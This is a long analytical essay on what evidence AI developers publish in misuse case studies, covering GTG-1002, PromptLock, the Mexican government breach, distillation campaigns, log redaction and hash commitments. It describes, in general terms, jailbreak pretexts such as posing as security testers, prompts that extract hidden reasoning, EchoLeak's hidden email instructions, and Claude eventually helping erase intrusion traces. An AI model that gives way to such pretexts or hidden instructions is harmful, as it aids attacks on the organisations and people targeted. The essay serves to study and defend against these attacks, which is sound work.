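Forrester defended Anthropic on different grounds, arguing that the security community had complained for years about companies hiding their breaches, and part of it was now dismissing a company that had volunteered one. That is a fair point about incentives, but it doesn't show that the account was accurate. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but still wanted to know which tasks AI had really sped up and how often people had to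 step in.

The critics were right to fault the report for omitting indicators. A list of the group's servers would have let any company search its own logs, and a few independent matches would have confirmed that the campaign took place. Anthropic may have had a good reason to wait, such as an open investigation, but it did not give one in the report. Hashes of the tools would have been less useful, since legitimate security testers run the same programs.

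The choice of what to publish was also odd. Anthropic explained how the attackers split an intrusion into harmless-looking tasks, posed as security testers to get the model to cooperate, and passed results between agents. A list of addresses would have taught other attackers much less.

However, indicators would not have settled the argument over the 80 to 90% figure, because Anthropic based it on the speed and volume of requests and on patterns of activity, all from its own records. Anthropic also treated the large difference between the amount of data going into Claude and the amount of text coming out as a sign that the model was analyzing stolen files rather than writing explanations for a person to read.

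Anthropic first wrote that the AI made "thousands of requests per second". The day after publication, it changed this to thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second. This was a very large error in one of the main pieces of evidence for autonomy. The corrected speed is still faster than a person can type, so the conclusion may still hold, but ordinary scanning software is also faster than a person.

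It is also unclear what the percentage measures. The full report describes it as a share of "tactical" work, while the shorter announcement describes it as a share of the whole campaign. In Anthropic's two worked examples, Claude worked for one to six hours and a person spent two to twenty minutes on review. Neither example includes the time spent building the attack framework, which Klein called the hardest part of the system and "human intensive". He estimated that the campaign would otherwise have needed about ten people. AI's share of the work is much higher when measured by commands than by skilled labor.

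Some of the evidence linking the operation to China was also private. Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behavior of earlier state-sponsored groups, and targets that fit the interests of the Ministry of State Security. The operators also worked office hours, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. He said he had more evidence that he could not disclose. Publishing the addresses would have let other researchers look for the infrastructure overlap themselves.

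Repetition can make a case like this look better supported than it is. CyberScoop's article opened by saying Anthropic had claimed at least 30 breaches, when Anthropic had claimed about 30 targets and only a handful of successes. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' techniques that many security teams use, now has an entry for the campaign, which makes the case easier to find but adds no evidence. The entry also blurs the difference between targets and breaches by describing operations from reconnaissance to data theft "at approximately 30 entities".

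### How PromptLock's real authors came to light

Published samples had already helped correct a mistake about one of Google's five families. In August 2025 the Slovak security company ESET announced that samples it had found on VirusTotal were the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. ESET had no evidence of a victim and thought from the start that the program was probably a proof of concept or unfinished work.

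Researchers at New York University then recognized the program as their own. It was a prototype they had built for an academic study, *Ransomware 3.0*, to find out whether a language model could run a ransomware attack. During testing, they had uploaded it to VirusTotal, where ESET found it with no label identifying its creators.

Because ESET had published the hashes of the samples and described how the program worked, the researchers who wrote it could compare these details with their own files. ESET's correction said only that the prototype closely resembled its samples, so the researchers may have recognized the design without matching a hash. If ESET had announced AI-powered ransomware without giving details, the researchers would have had much less to compare with their own work, and people might still believe that criminals wrote the program.

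ESET kept the label "first known AI-powered ransomware" after the correction, which is defensible because the program did what ESET described. The samples proved that the program existed, but no one could tell from them who had made it or why.

### Unit 42's study of 405 hashes

PromptLock was one of many such files. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, started with 405 hashes of malware that involved AI in some way. The team gathered the hashes from VirusTotal, published research and the company's own analysis system. It then searched for them in records from customers' computers and found only 12, or 3%.

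Most of the rest fell into three groups. The largest was demonstrations, some of which attacked only the computer they ran on or demanded payment to a Bitcoin address that nobody could collect from. The second was files that companies had uploaded to test their own defenses. The third was ordinary malware with the name of a well-known AI product on it.

This is good evidence that public collections exaggerate the problem, but the share of malware families in real use could be higher than the 3% found for files. Unit 42 searched for exact files, so it would have missed any copy that criminals had rebuilt before using, because rebuilding would have changed the hash. FunkSec, one of the ransomware families that did reach customers, went through seven builds in six days.

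The data are also old, since the records from customers' computers end in June 2025, fourteen months before publication, and so cover neither PromptLock nor GTG-1002. They come from one company's customers and omit any attack that its products did not detect. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) supports the same conclusion with more recent evidence. AI-enabled threats became more visible in the first half of 2026, but most added to existing methods rather than replacing them.

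Even for the 12 files that reached customers, the evidence that AI was involved is weak. Unit 42 included one because attackers had delivered it alongside lures with AI branding. It took FunkSec's seven builds in six days as a sign that a language model had helped, although any programmer can compile a program that often. Unit 42 concluded that AI changes how people write malware but not how it runs. This means that defenders' existing products still work, but also that a finished program usually contains little evidence that a model helped write it.

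Unit 42 printed the 12 hashes, so readers can check its counts. The text gives seven variants of FunkSec, but the list contains eight. The error doesn't affect the findings, but readers couldn't have found it without the list.

### The indicators in Anthropic's September 2026 report

Ten months after GTG-1002, Anthropic changed its practice and included indicators for many of the cases in its September 2026 report, among them the addresses attackers connected from, domains they controlled and the identifiers of their Telegram groups. Martin (2026) wrote in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, published in The Record, that security experts had largely applauded the report. He contrasted it with OpenAI's reporting, which he thought lacked this kind of detail. His main reservation was that Anthropic gave no overall figures for the misuse it detects.

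Martin also quoted David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google. Agranovich worried that headlines about Claude's role in attacks would punish Anthropic for disclosing them. "If we don't incentivize (or require) companies to share this stuff, they'll stop," he wrote.

Anthropic used the word "indicator" loosely. The indicators it gave for an operation that compiled files on religious leaders for the Chinese state included the types of people targeted, the layout of internal templates and typical state-security vocabulary. Another AI developer could look for these in its own users' sessions, but a company could not use them to check whether someone had broken into its network.

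GTG-20006 is the best case for comparing Anthropic's account with someone else's, because Microsoft had described the same hotel Wi-Fi operation in July. Both companies link the activity to a parent group, Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. They also describe the same sequence, in which the attackers redirected hotel guests, offered them fake updates and took over Microsoft 365 accounts by tricking people into approving a sign-in.

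Some of the smaller details match too. Anthropic listed Windows malware called CloudSyncSvc, and Microsoft found malware that installed itself as "Cloud Sync Service". Both companies also described malware that blocked updates to the victim's antivirus software. Anthropic also filled a gap in Microsoft's account. Microsoft had noticed that the affected networks used similar equipment and management systems, but was still investigating how the attackers got in. Anthropic reported that the attackers had used stolen administrator credentials at three or more companies that run hotel Wi-Fi.

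The Microsoft and Anthropic accounts are not independent, though. Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with its investigation, and Anthropic cited public reporting to support its attribution. The security company ReliaQuest had described part of the activity on July 23, a week before Microsoft, and seen it at conference centers as well as hotels. There is little reason to doubt that the attacks took place, since three companies reported them and anyone can search for the indicators.

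The evidence that the group used AI is much weaker. Microsoft wrote that the group used AI in a significant portion of its operations, but its public evidence came mainly from one password-stealing script. The script was unusually tidy and full of comments explaining each decision, including how to avoid particular Microsoft detections. From this, Microsoft concluded only that the author "might have leveraged AI-assisted code generation". Microsoft also saw the group revise its main malware quickly, which fits Anthropic's account of agents that rebuilt any file antivirus software caught. A well-staffed team of programmers could have written the same script and revised the malware as quickly, and only Anthropic's records can link the work to Claude.

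### Dating apps with a split release

Anthropic could publish some indicators and withhold others. In one of its fraud cases, a Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to play most of the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 personas, which had exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people. The personas had instructions never to admit that they were automated. The studio also hired real people for video calls, which made the apps more convincing.

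Anthropic published a list of the infrastructure it believed the studio controlled. The list contained several domains, a server address, the technical names of two apps and ten of the brand names the apps appeared under. Anthropic told only Apple and Google which accounts had published the apps and how the apps got through app-store review.

This division seems sensible. A person who had spent money on one of the apps could recognize its name, but not a hash or an address. Security companies could block the domains. Only Apple and Google could remove the apps, and they were best placed to find the studio's other products through its publisher accounts. A precise account of how the apps passed review could have helped other fraudsters do the same.

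Anthropic described the evasion in general terms. The apps contained a component that became active only during review, and the studio varied the code so the stores wouldn't notice how similar the apps were. A developer of fraudulent apps might get an idea from this description but would still have to work out how to implement it.

The split also limits what outsiders can check. They can look up who registered the domains and whether the two named apps connect to them, but they can't confirm that the other apps belong to the same studio, because the publisher accounts that would link them are private. Some of the brand names, such as Haven and Grace Chat, are ordinary words that an innocent company might also use, so a name alone is poor grounds for accusing anyone. Outsiders also can't tell from the public list whether Claude or another model wrote the messages.

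### Influence operations leave their output in public

An influence operation only works if it publishes, so its websites and posts are both indicators and evidence of the activity.

One of Anthropic's cases involved a French advertising agency, LKM Company, that produced political content for paying clients. Anthropic linked it to about 70 false news sites, 70 matching accounts on X and more than 250 other accounts that posted comments. The sites had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Investigators could connect outlets that looked independent because the agency had registered the domains within ten weeks and hosted all the sites together.

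Anyone with the domains could repeat most of that work. Registration dates and hosting records are often public, and a reader could search for pairs of articles that give the same story opposite political slants, which Anthropic described as one of the agency's methods. Readers could also roughly check the claim that few real people paid attention, since X displays the number of replies and views on each post. These indicators also stay useful longer than server addresses, which are hard to investigate once they are dead, because a web archive may keep a deleted article for years.

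Publishing the names of false news sites does little harm. It may send them a few curious visitors, and the operator learns which sites investigators have connected. Other propagandists learn nothing from a list of domains. A developer therefore needs a better reason to withhold them than to withhold a server's address in a hacking case. OpenAI nevertheless withheld the outlets' names in the case of the invented Iranian journalists.

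Outsiders with the domains could read every article on the 70 sites and still not know which ones Claude wrote, or whether the agency's staff rewrote them before publication.

### Inferring the model's role from indicators

Some investigators have tried to infer AI use from outside. In October 2025 the security firm Volexity published indicators for a hacking group that it believed was linked to China, and concluded with high confidence that the group used language models. It based this conclusion on a combination of signs, including nonsensical decisions, a fast pace and a wide variety of campaigns. Volexity warned, as quoted in The Stack, that "no single data point can provide conclusive evidence of LLM usage". This method is reasonable, but it can't measure how much of the work the model did, and the signs will become less useful as models make fewer strange mistakes.

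Malware that calls a model while it runs is the main exception, because an analyst who has the file, as with PromptLock or PromptFlux, can read the instructions to the model and see which parts of the program depend on the answers. This is why outsiders could assess the malware families Google reported so quickly. GTG-1002, by contrast, had Claude operate ordinary tools from the attackers' side, so even a victim who kept perfect records would have seen scans and logins that could have come from a person or a script.

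Lists of techniques have the same limitation, as Anthropic's staff found when they returned to the case seven months later. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) compared GTG-1002 with other banned accounts by sorting their activity into MITRE ATT&CK categories. GTG-1002 had used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of actors Anthropic rated as medium risk and fewer than several it rated as low risk. Anthropic still gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100 because of the way its agents linked one step to the next, which ATT&CK had no category for. The score is Anthropic's own and partly reflects its view of what the model contributed, so it can't serve as independent proof of autonomy.

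AI may also make indicators less useful for linking victims to one another, which is their best use. Investigators often connect two break-ins by finding the same malware in both. Uren (2026), in *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, discussed a report by the security company Bitdefender on a Chinese espionage group that was using AI to expand its collection of malware. Bitdefender described seven families of remote-access tools. If other groups do the same, Uren expects it to become much harder to sort attacks by actor, because two victims of one attacker might have no file in common.

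## Transcripts and logs, in full, in part or in summary

A server address can help show that an attack took place, but readers usually need the session transcript to see what the model did. Logs, the wider records that software keeps as it runs, add the time of each step and whether it succeeded. With both, a reader can see which requests the model refused, how often a person corrected it, and how much of the finished work it wrote.

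A developer could edit a transcript or make one up, though. Publishing a hash of the log before removing anything from it would rule out later changes.

Full transcripts are also among the riskiest materials to publish. The wording of a successful prompt may be the most useful part to an attacker. In September 2026, Anthropic described an AI lab that sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to find out which ones would make the model reveal its hidden reasoning. Most failed, and the lab used the rest in a larger campaign. If Anthropic had published the successful prompts, the next lab would not have needed to run that test. Working code in a transcript also saves attackers effort, and the developer's own notes on a session can show them what its filters detect.

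Transcripts also contain data about innocent people, some of whom never chose to use the developer's product. Anthropic found that two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, had secretly passed their customers' requests to Claude. A third, Xiaomi, replayed its users' sessions through Claude to produce training data. As a result, Anthropic's records contained the names and contact details of hundreds of Xiaomi users, along with working login credentials for a Russian government database.

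### One log entry at five levels

A developer can remove the dangerous parts of a transcript, but each removal also takes away something that readers could have checked. Suppose that Larkspur's logs on the invoice gang contain this entry, followed by the script itself:

> 12 March, 09:14:07. Account 5521, Rotterdam. The user writes: "It's for our accounts team. Put replies that mention a payment in one folder and complaints in another. Piet spent all Thursday doing this by hand." The user attaches 212 emails. The first, from Dana Whitlock at Bramley Hinges, reads "We paid this on Monday." The model writes an 11-line script and runs it. The script moves 212 files with no errors. The bulk-mail filter score is 0.62, and the limit is 0.70.

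**Full text.** If the entry is genuine, it is strong evidence of what the model did, and it helps with four of the other five claims. The emails suggest that the invoices went out, and one company confirms that it paid. A first name and a city might help identify the gang. The remark about Thursday suggests how much work the model saved, though only the user vouches for it. The entry can't show whether Larkspur's ban worked. An attacker would get a pretext that the model accepted, a working script, the score that triggers the filter, and the name of someone who has already paid a fake invoice.

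**Excerpt with removals.** Larkspur could cut the entry down to this:

> On 12 March, the user attaches 212 emails and writes, "Put replies that mention a payment in one folder and complaints in another. [Name] spent all Thursday doing this by hand." The model writes a script [removed] and runs it. The script moves 212 files without errors.

Readers can still see what the model did and roughly how much work it saved, and an attacker learns that the model can sort email. But readers no longer have evidence of who did it or of any harm, and they have little evidence that the emails were connected to fraud.

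**Paraphrase.** Larkspur could also describe the entry in its own words:

> In March, a member of the gang had our model write and run a script that sorted more than 200 replies to fake invoices.

This sounds more damning than the log because Larkspur has added its own conclusions. The log entry contains no reference to a gang or to the invoices being fake. Larkspur may have good evidence for both, but readers can't tell which parts come from the log and which are Larkspur's interpretation. A paraphrase gives an attacker an idea at most, but it can also state all six claims without letting readers check any of them.

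**Structured record.** Here Larkspur keeps the same few facts about every step:

> 12 March, 09:14:07; tool: file manager; action: move 212 files; outcome: success; refused: no.

A single record like this is almost useless as evidence, because moving 212 files looks the same in a fraud as in ordinary office work. Several thousand records would be good evidence of what the model did and, to a lesser extent, of how much it contributed. Readers could measure the pace of the work and count the failures and refusals. In the GTG-1002 case, they could have tested Anthropic's claim that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and seen that the model was not handling thousands of requests per second. Attackers would learn little unless the records continued up to the ban, which might let them work out which action triggered it.

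**Totals.** The shortest version gives only counts:

> In March the gang's accounts made 3,140 requests. The model refused 12.

Readers can compare these numbers with those from other months or other companies, but they can't redo the count. The numbers support only one of the six claims, the one about what the model did, and they show only that it answered many requests. Attackers might learn from a low refusal rate that the model is easy to misuse, but they could find that out by trying it.

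### What the companies have printed

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly publish paraphrases and totals, and occasionally quote a line. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) is typical. It covers accounts, probably in China, that used ChatGPT to write comments and draw cartoons attacking American trade policy. OpenAI paraphrased the prompts and quoted a few words, such as "water army", one user's name for the social media accounts they ran. It also included screenshots of the resulting posts, which were already public.

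The same users asked ChatGPT to design a system for monitoring social media. OpenAI wrote that the model produced about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but no ideas for collecting it. Readers have to trust that description to judge whether ChatGPT helped build a surveillance tool. OpenAI could have printed the 500 words, since such general advice would hardly have helped anyone else.

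Material attackers have already sent is usually the safest to reproduce. In its February 2026 report, OpenAI showed a golf-themed reply that romance scammers had left on a stranger's Facebook post. Other targets who see the reply might recognize the approach, and the scammers learn nothing from seeing their own message.

Documents that users paste into a session are harder to interpret. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reported OpenAI's conclusion that Chinese law enforcement was running a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent. The evidence included status reports from the user who wanted help with a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. An outsider with the full text of those reports would still need other evidence that the operations took place.

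Google Threat Intelligence Group's February 2026 report quoted one sentence in which a user from APT31, a Chinese state hacking group, claimed to be a security researcher trying out a tool. The quote shows readers how the group presented itself, and attackers learn little from it because Anthropic had already described a similar pretext in the GTG-1002 case.

All three companies have also described campaigns to copy their models' reasoning through distillation, which means training one model on the output of a stronger one. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts and quoted part of one instruction, about the language Gemini should reason in. It also gave one line each on the campaign's scale, apparent aim and outcome. Outsiders can't tell from part of one prompt whether the rest belonged to the same campaign. But another developer could search its own logs for similar wording,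 and attackers learned only of a technique that Google said it could already recognize.

Anthropic's September report gave what the company called a small sample of the techniques it had seen, and otherwise relied on descriptions and totals. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, and more than 23 million to Moonshot. In an advisory the same month, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI summarized the activity of six companies as "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" (tokens are the fragments of text that models process). Those numbers are too broad for anyone to check Anthropic's figures against them.

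OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explained in words that the operators manipulated the model into reproducing its protected reasoning in readable form, without breaking OpenAI's encryption. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, and the number of users reached 15,000 by July 28. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but gave no technical evidence, and told CyberScoop it was withholding further information "for security reasons."

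That may be a good reason for OpenAI to hide exactly how it identified the operators, but it could have said what kind of evidence it had. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February, did this in one sentence. Anthropic had linked an earlier campaign to Moonshot because data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check the match, but they know what to ask about, and Moonshot knows what it would have to rebut.

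In its September report, Anthropic also accused Moonshot of using much the same method that OpenAI described. The similarity makes both accounts more believable, but OpenAI shared information about the incident with industry groups, so the two companies may not have reached their conclusions independently.

### Logs recovered by outsiders

Outsiders have sometimes obtained records of AI sessions from the attacker's side. In February 2026 the Israeli company Gambit Security reported that a hacker had used Claude to break into Mexican government bodies, and gave journalists parts of the transcripts. TechBriefly's *195 million Mexican taxpayer records exposed in Claude driven breach* (2026) reported that Claude had written thousands of detailed reports containing attack plans. Claude also ran thousands of commands on government networks, according to a news report quoted in Schneier's *Claude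 Used to Hack Mexican Government*.

Unusually, an outside company brought this transcript to the developer. Anthropic investigated, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts involved, so it apparently found matching sessions in its own records. This makes it very unlikely that Gambit or the hacker invented the logs.

In April a second company, Oasis Security, published its own analysis, *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026). It used AI logs and other files from the attacker's infrastructure, and found repeated attempts to get past Claude's safeguards and AI-assisted work at several stages of the attack. This strengthens the case that Claude did much of the work, but Oasis and Gambit may have been reading the same files.

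Later work also corrected the first news stories. TechBriefly had reported that the campaign began in December and lasted about a month. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) dated it from late December to mid-February and counted nine government agencies. Check Point contrasted the case with GTG-1002, which only Anthropic's own monitoring had detected.

Even these logs did not settle how much harm the hacker had done. SC Media reported that the stolen data included nearly 195 million taxpayer records, and that Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute denied the breach. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the records must include companies, people who have died, or duplicates. A log can show that a command copied a database without showing whether the data were genuine or current. The stolen files would be better evidence, but nobody could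 safely publish them.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization that tracks AI incidents, nevertheless recorded the case as harm that had occurred. Its entry, *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026), mentions the denials but accepts "the report and expert analysis", in an explanation that the site labels as AI-generated. The entry adds no independent evidence because, as Ezell and colleagues point out, the OECD's monitor takes its cases from news articles.

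Logs are especially useful for measuring how much the model contributed. In July 2026 the security company Trend Micro described how a criminal had used Gemini CLI, a tool for giving Google's model commands in a text window, to move the server that controlled a botnet (a network of infected computers). After one short instruction, the model moved the server and fixed the errors that came up. Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026) reported that the job took six minutes and that the criminal did none of the debugging.

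This account is much more precise than a phrase like "AI-assisted attack". But the model was following a two-page guide that the criminal had asked AI to write from the old setup, so the six minutes don't include the preparation. An experienced administrator with the same guide might also have worked quickly.

Outsiders can recover such logs only when attackers leave them accessible, so these cases probably represent careless operators better than disciplined ones.

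### How redaction fails

Most developers will need to publish something between a full transcript and a total. One risk of removing material is that readers can reconstruct it from what remains. Larkspur removed its 11-line script but described what the script did, and any capable model could write another from that description. Removing code protects more when the code exploits a flaw that the surrounding text doesn't explain.

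Removing one phrase from a published prompt gives little protection, because an attacker can try thousands of replacements automatically. The lab that tested 12,000 techniques on Claude could easily have done this. The length of a blacked-out name can also help identify someone. For example, a colleague may recognize Piet from a four-letter gap beside a date and a city. Using the same marker for every removal hides the length, but the surrounding words may still identify the person.

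Removing secrets only from the readable text can also leave others in the log. Some logs include the model's reasoning in encrypted form, and the newsletter weijinresearch warns that this material may contain users' private data. If a developer or user deletes names from the visible text but shares the encrypted blocks, any private data in them stays private only if nobody can turn the blocks back into text, and the distillation campaigns managed to do that.

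An accurate excerpt can also mislead. In the Mexican case, Claims Journal (2026) quoted Claude's response to a request to erase traces of the intrusion: "Specific instructions about deleting logs and hiding history are red flags". The hacker then stopped arguing and gave Claude a detailed plan, and Claude eventually complied. Anthropic could have quoted only the warning as evidence that its safeguards worked, and a critic could have used only the later commands to argue the opposite. Publishing a structured record of the whole session with the excerpt would make such selection much easier to spot.

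Short excerpts can make misuse look innocent too. Google found malware, which it named HONESTCUE, that sent Gemini a fixed prompt asking for code. It noted that the prompt would probably not look malicious to anyone who saw it without the malware. In the dating-app case, Anthropic wrote that the instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, and that no single exchange revealed the deception. Even thousands of complete chats might not have exposed the fraud without the studio's other records.

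Removing names from a log may not make the people in it anonymous. Anthropic identified Moonshot's staff by comparing request data with public profiles, and anyone could do the same with data that a developer published. The risk is greatest for people with unusual jobs or projects. A developer therefore has to consider what an employer, a rival or a government already knows about the people in a log, which is hard to predict for every reader.

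### Public totals with controlled access to detail

MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the jailbreak benchmark described earlier, has a detailed policy for choosing what to publish. Maple and colleagues gave each of the eight models an overall grade, but reported results for each type of harm only as an average across all eight. Readers can see that jailbreaks sharply increased unsafe answers about weapons, but not which model was easiest to exploit for that purpose.

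Maple and colleagues treated every release as irreversible and judged it by the worst harm that could realistically follow. They asked how severe and widespread the harm might be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether the material had a lawful use. They also asked who was likely to act on the material, and whether those people lacked information or physical supplies.

MLCommons answered these questions differently for different harms. The need for specialized knowledge is a major obstacle to making weapons that could kill large numbers of people, so MLCommons expects never to publish results on these weapons in more detail than averages across models. Content that sexually exploits children has no lawful use, but MLCommons expects to publish results for each model in future because child-safety experts advised that these would help organizations that respond to such abuse.

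It will do so only with margins of error, as one of its member organizations suggested. It could not yet meet that condition because its automated judges still made too many mistakes. Case studies would benefit from the same rule. Anthropic published its count of 151 million exchanges without a margin of error, even though the count depends on its judgment about which accounts belonged to Alibaba.

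Authorized auditors and researchers can see the prompts, the models' answers, the human ratings and the scoring records. Maple and colleagues write that checking should not depend on a developer's own assurances. The outside scrutiny they report so far is modest, and includes a member organization's review of how they implemented the attacks.

The policy would need changes before AI developers could use it for misuse cases. MLCommons withholds prompts partly because model makers could train on them and improve their scores without making their models more robust. But a developer reporting real misuse may have reason to share a harmful prompt with other companies, so that they can train their models to refuse it. Real transcripts also contain the private data of victims and bystanders, so even authorized readers may need redacted copies. Outside examiners who read the full log would have to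 work under stronger safeguards.

### Records that a developer should keep

Controlled access only works if the developer has kept the evidence. Ezell and colleagues list what AI companies should put in an incident report and what they should keep in case investigators ask for more. They wrote the list to help investigators find out how AI agents caused harm, including through misuse, but most of it would also help someone check a developer's case study.

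| Kind of record | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | A redacted log, or the parts that reveal nothing sensitive | All inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, including written reasoning, with times, locations, and anonymized user and session identifiers |
| The AI system | Exact model and version, public documentation, and settings that affect its answers | Training and safety documentation, test results, and a list of changes in each version |
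| Tools | Each tool's name, version, abilities and access requirements, and what user data it collects | What the agent tried to do with the tool, what came back, how it gained access, any errors, and the tool's state before and after |

Ezell and colleagues illustrate the need for these records with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Attackers could hide instructions in an email that made the AI assistant reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. Outsiders could tell from the public notices what had gone wrong, but not whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's own or had recognized them as malicious and followed them anyway. To find out, investigators would need the email, the intermediate steps and the model's reasoning. Even then, the written reasoning might not match how the model reached its answer.

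With records of the model version and its settings as well as the transcript, investigators with access to that version could give it the original prompts and see whether it produced similar work. The exact wording would often differ, but if the model repeatedly failed at a task it had supposedly completed, that would cast doubt on the developer's account. Investigators could also ask people to do the task without the model, to better estimate how much the model contributed.

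Keeping everything forever would be expensive and would endanger users' privacy. When Ezell and colleagues wrote their paper in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. They recommend a similar arrangement, with longer storage when an investigation begins or when an agent does riskier work. With a short default period, however, records may be deleted before outsiders discover a case. The Mexican intrusions began in December and became public in late February, so under a 30-day limit the earliest sessions could have been deleted unless Anthropic had already flagged them.

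Some customers have zero-data-retention agreements. Anthropic could not see the virologists' sessions because they ran through a service with such an agreement. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible in these cases, and suggest restricting who can get the agreements, which could reduce misuse.

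## Hash commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A developer that can't publish its full log can still prove a few things about it. A hash commitment shows that a record hasn't changed, and a zero-knowledge proof shows that a secret record passes a test. Anthropic has used commitments for thousands of software flaws, and Google has used a zero-knowledge proof for an attack that nobody can carry out yet. Both companies ran into problems that would also affect misuse case studies.

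### How a hash commitment works

Suppose Larkspur can't release its March log of the invoice gang's sessions until September, when the police expect to finish their investigation. It could commit to the log now in four steps:

1. Generate a long random number, for example one of 128 bits, and add it to the end of the log.
2. Compute the hash of the log and the random number together.
3. Publish the hash in March and keep everything else secret.
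4. Publish the log and the random number in September, so that anyone can compute the hash again and compare it with the one from March.

To change the log without being caught, Larkspur would have to prepare two different logs with the same hash before publishing anything. That would take around 2<sup>128</sup> attempts with a modern 256-bit hash, far more than any computer could make.

The random number, often called a salt, stops people from guessing the record. Suppose Larkspur commits to the address of the gang's server without a salt. IPv4, the common type of network address, has only 2<sup>32</sup> possible values, or about 4.3 billion, so anyone can hash them all and look for a match. This takes 72 minutes at a million hashes a second, and a good graphics card can do it in seconds. With a secret 128-bit salt, a guesser would have to try every possible salt with every address, or 2<sup>160</sup>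 combinations.

Some longer records are just as easy to guess. A structured record of one step in Larkspur's log gives the time, the tool, the number of files, the outcome and whether the model refused. A reader who knows the date has 86,400 possible seconds to try. With ten possible tools, up to 1,000 files, two outcomes and a yes or no for refusal, there are about 3.5 billion combinations, fewer than the number of IPv4 addresses.

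The gang has an even easier job because it knows what it typed. If Larkspur left out the random number, Grey Heron could hash copies of its own sessions and find out which ones Larkspur had caught.

### Opening one part of a log

With a single hash, Larkspur has to reveal the whole log or nothing. A *hash tree* lets it reveal one part. Larkspur divides the log into eight segments, gives each its own random number, and then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash is left:

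| Level | Hashes | What Larkspur hashes to get them |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom | A1 to A8 | One log segment each, with its random number |
| Second | B1, B2, B3, B4 | A1 with A2, A3 with A4, A5 with A6, A7 with A8 |
| Third | C1, C2 | B1 with B2, B3 with B4 |
| Top | R | C1 with C2 |

In March, Larkspur publishes only R. Later it reveals segment 3, in which the model wrote the script, by publishing the segment with its random number and the hashes A4, B1 and C2. A reader hashes segment 3 to get A3, combines A3 with A4 to get B2, combines B1 with B2 to get C1, and combines C1 with C2. If the result is R, segment 3 was in the log in March and nobody has changed it since.

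The other seven segments stay secret. A4 is the hash of segment 4 alone, so if that segment is short or predictable, only its random number prevents someone from guessing it. The method also works for very large logs, because opening one segment out of a million takes only 20 extra hashes.

Larkspur could still choose the segment that makes it look best. Readers can prevent this by having someone else pick the segments at random after Larkspur has published R, perhaps using public lottery numbers. If two of the eight segments contradict the case study, a random draw of three would include at least one of them 64% of the time. But no draw would reveal a ninth segment that Larkspur had left out of the tree.

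### Anthropic's ledger of software flaws

Anthropic began publishing hashes of this kind on April 7, 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. More than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, so Anthropic could describe very few of them. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) admitted in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that this made some of their claims hard to verify. They printed 15 hashes of flaw reports and attack programs and promised to publish each document after its disclosure period.

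In May, Anthropic turned this into a public ledger. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, told a security mailing list that the company had by then disclosed 1,596 flaws to the people who maintain the software. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects. The ledger had 7,349 entries, including flaws that Anthropic had not yet reported to anyone. Each entry is the hash of one finding, and the public sees more as the finding moves through disclosure:

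| Stage | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| The maintainer doesn't know yet | The hash and a commitment date |
| Anthropic has sent its report | Also the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery |
| The disclosure window has closed | Also the project, the type of flaw and an identifier, usually with the document behind the hash |

Attackers learn little they can use from this. Before the window closes, they learn that Anthropic holds a certain number of flaws and how serious it thinks some of them are, but not which software to search, which would help them most.

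Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to check an entry. A reader downloads the document, computes its hash and compares it with the one in the ledger. The document must follow a strict format, because one extra space would change the hash. The document includes a description of the flaw, the steps that reproduce it and a hash of the attack program, so Anthropic can commit to the program without publishing it.

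The list of contents doesn't include a random number. Leaving it out is probably safe for a detailed report, since nobody could guess every word of it, but the same format would be unsafe for network addresses or short log entries, which can be guessed.

Anthropic never removes a hash from the ledger, even if it withdraws the finding. This rule prevents an old trick. Larkspur could publish the hashes of ten reports that each blame a different gang, wait for the police to arrest someone, and open only the report that turned out to be right. If all ten hashes stay on the page, readers can ask about the other nine. But if Anthropic withdrew a finding before opening it, the ledger shows only the hash, the date and the word "withdrawn", so readers may not find an answer there.

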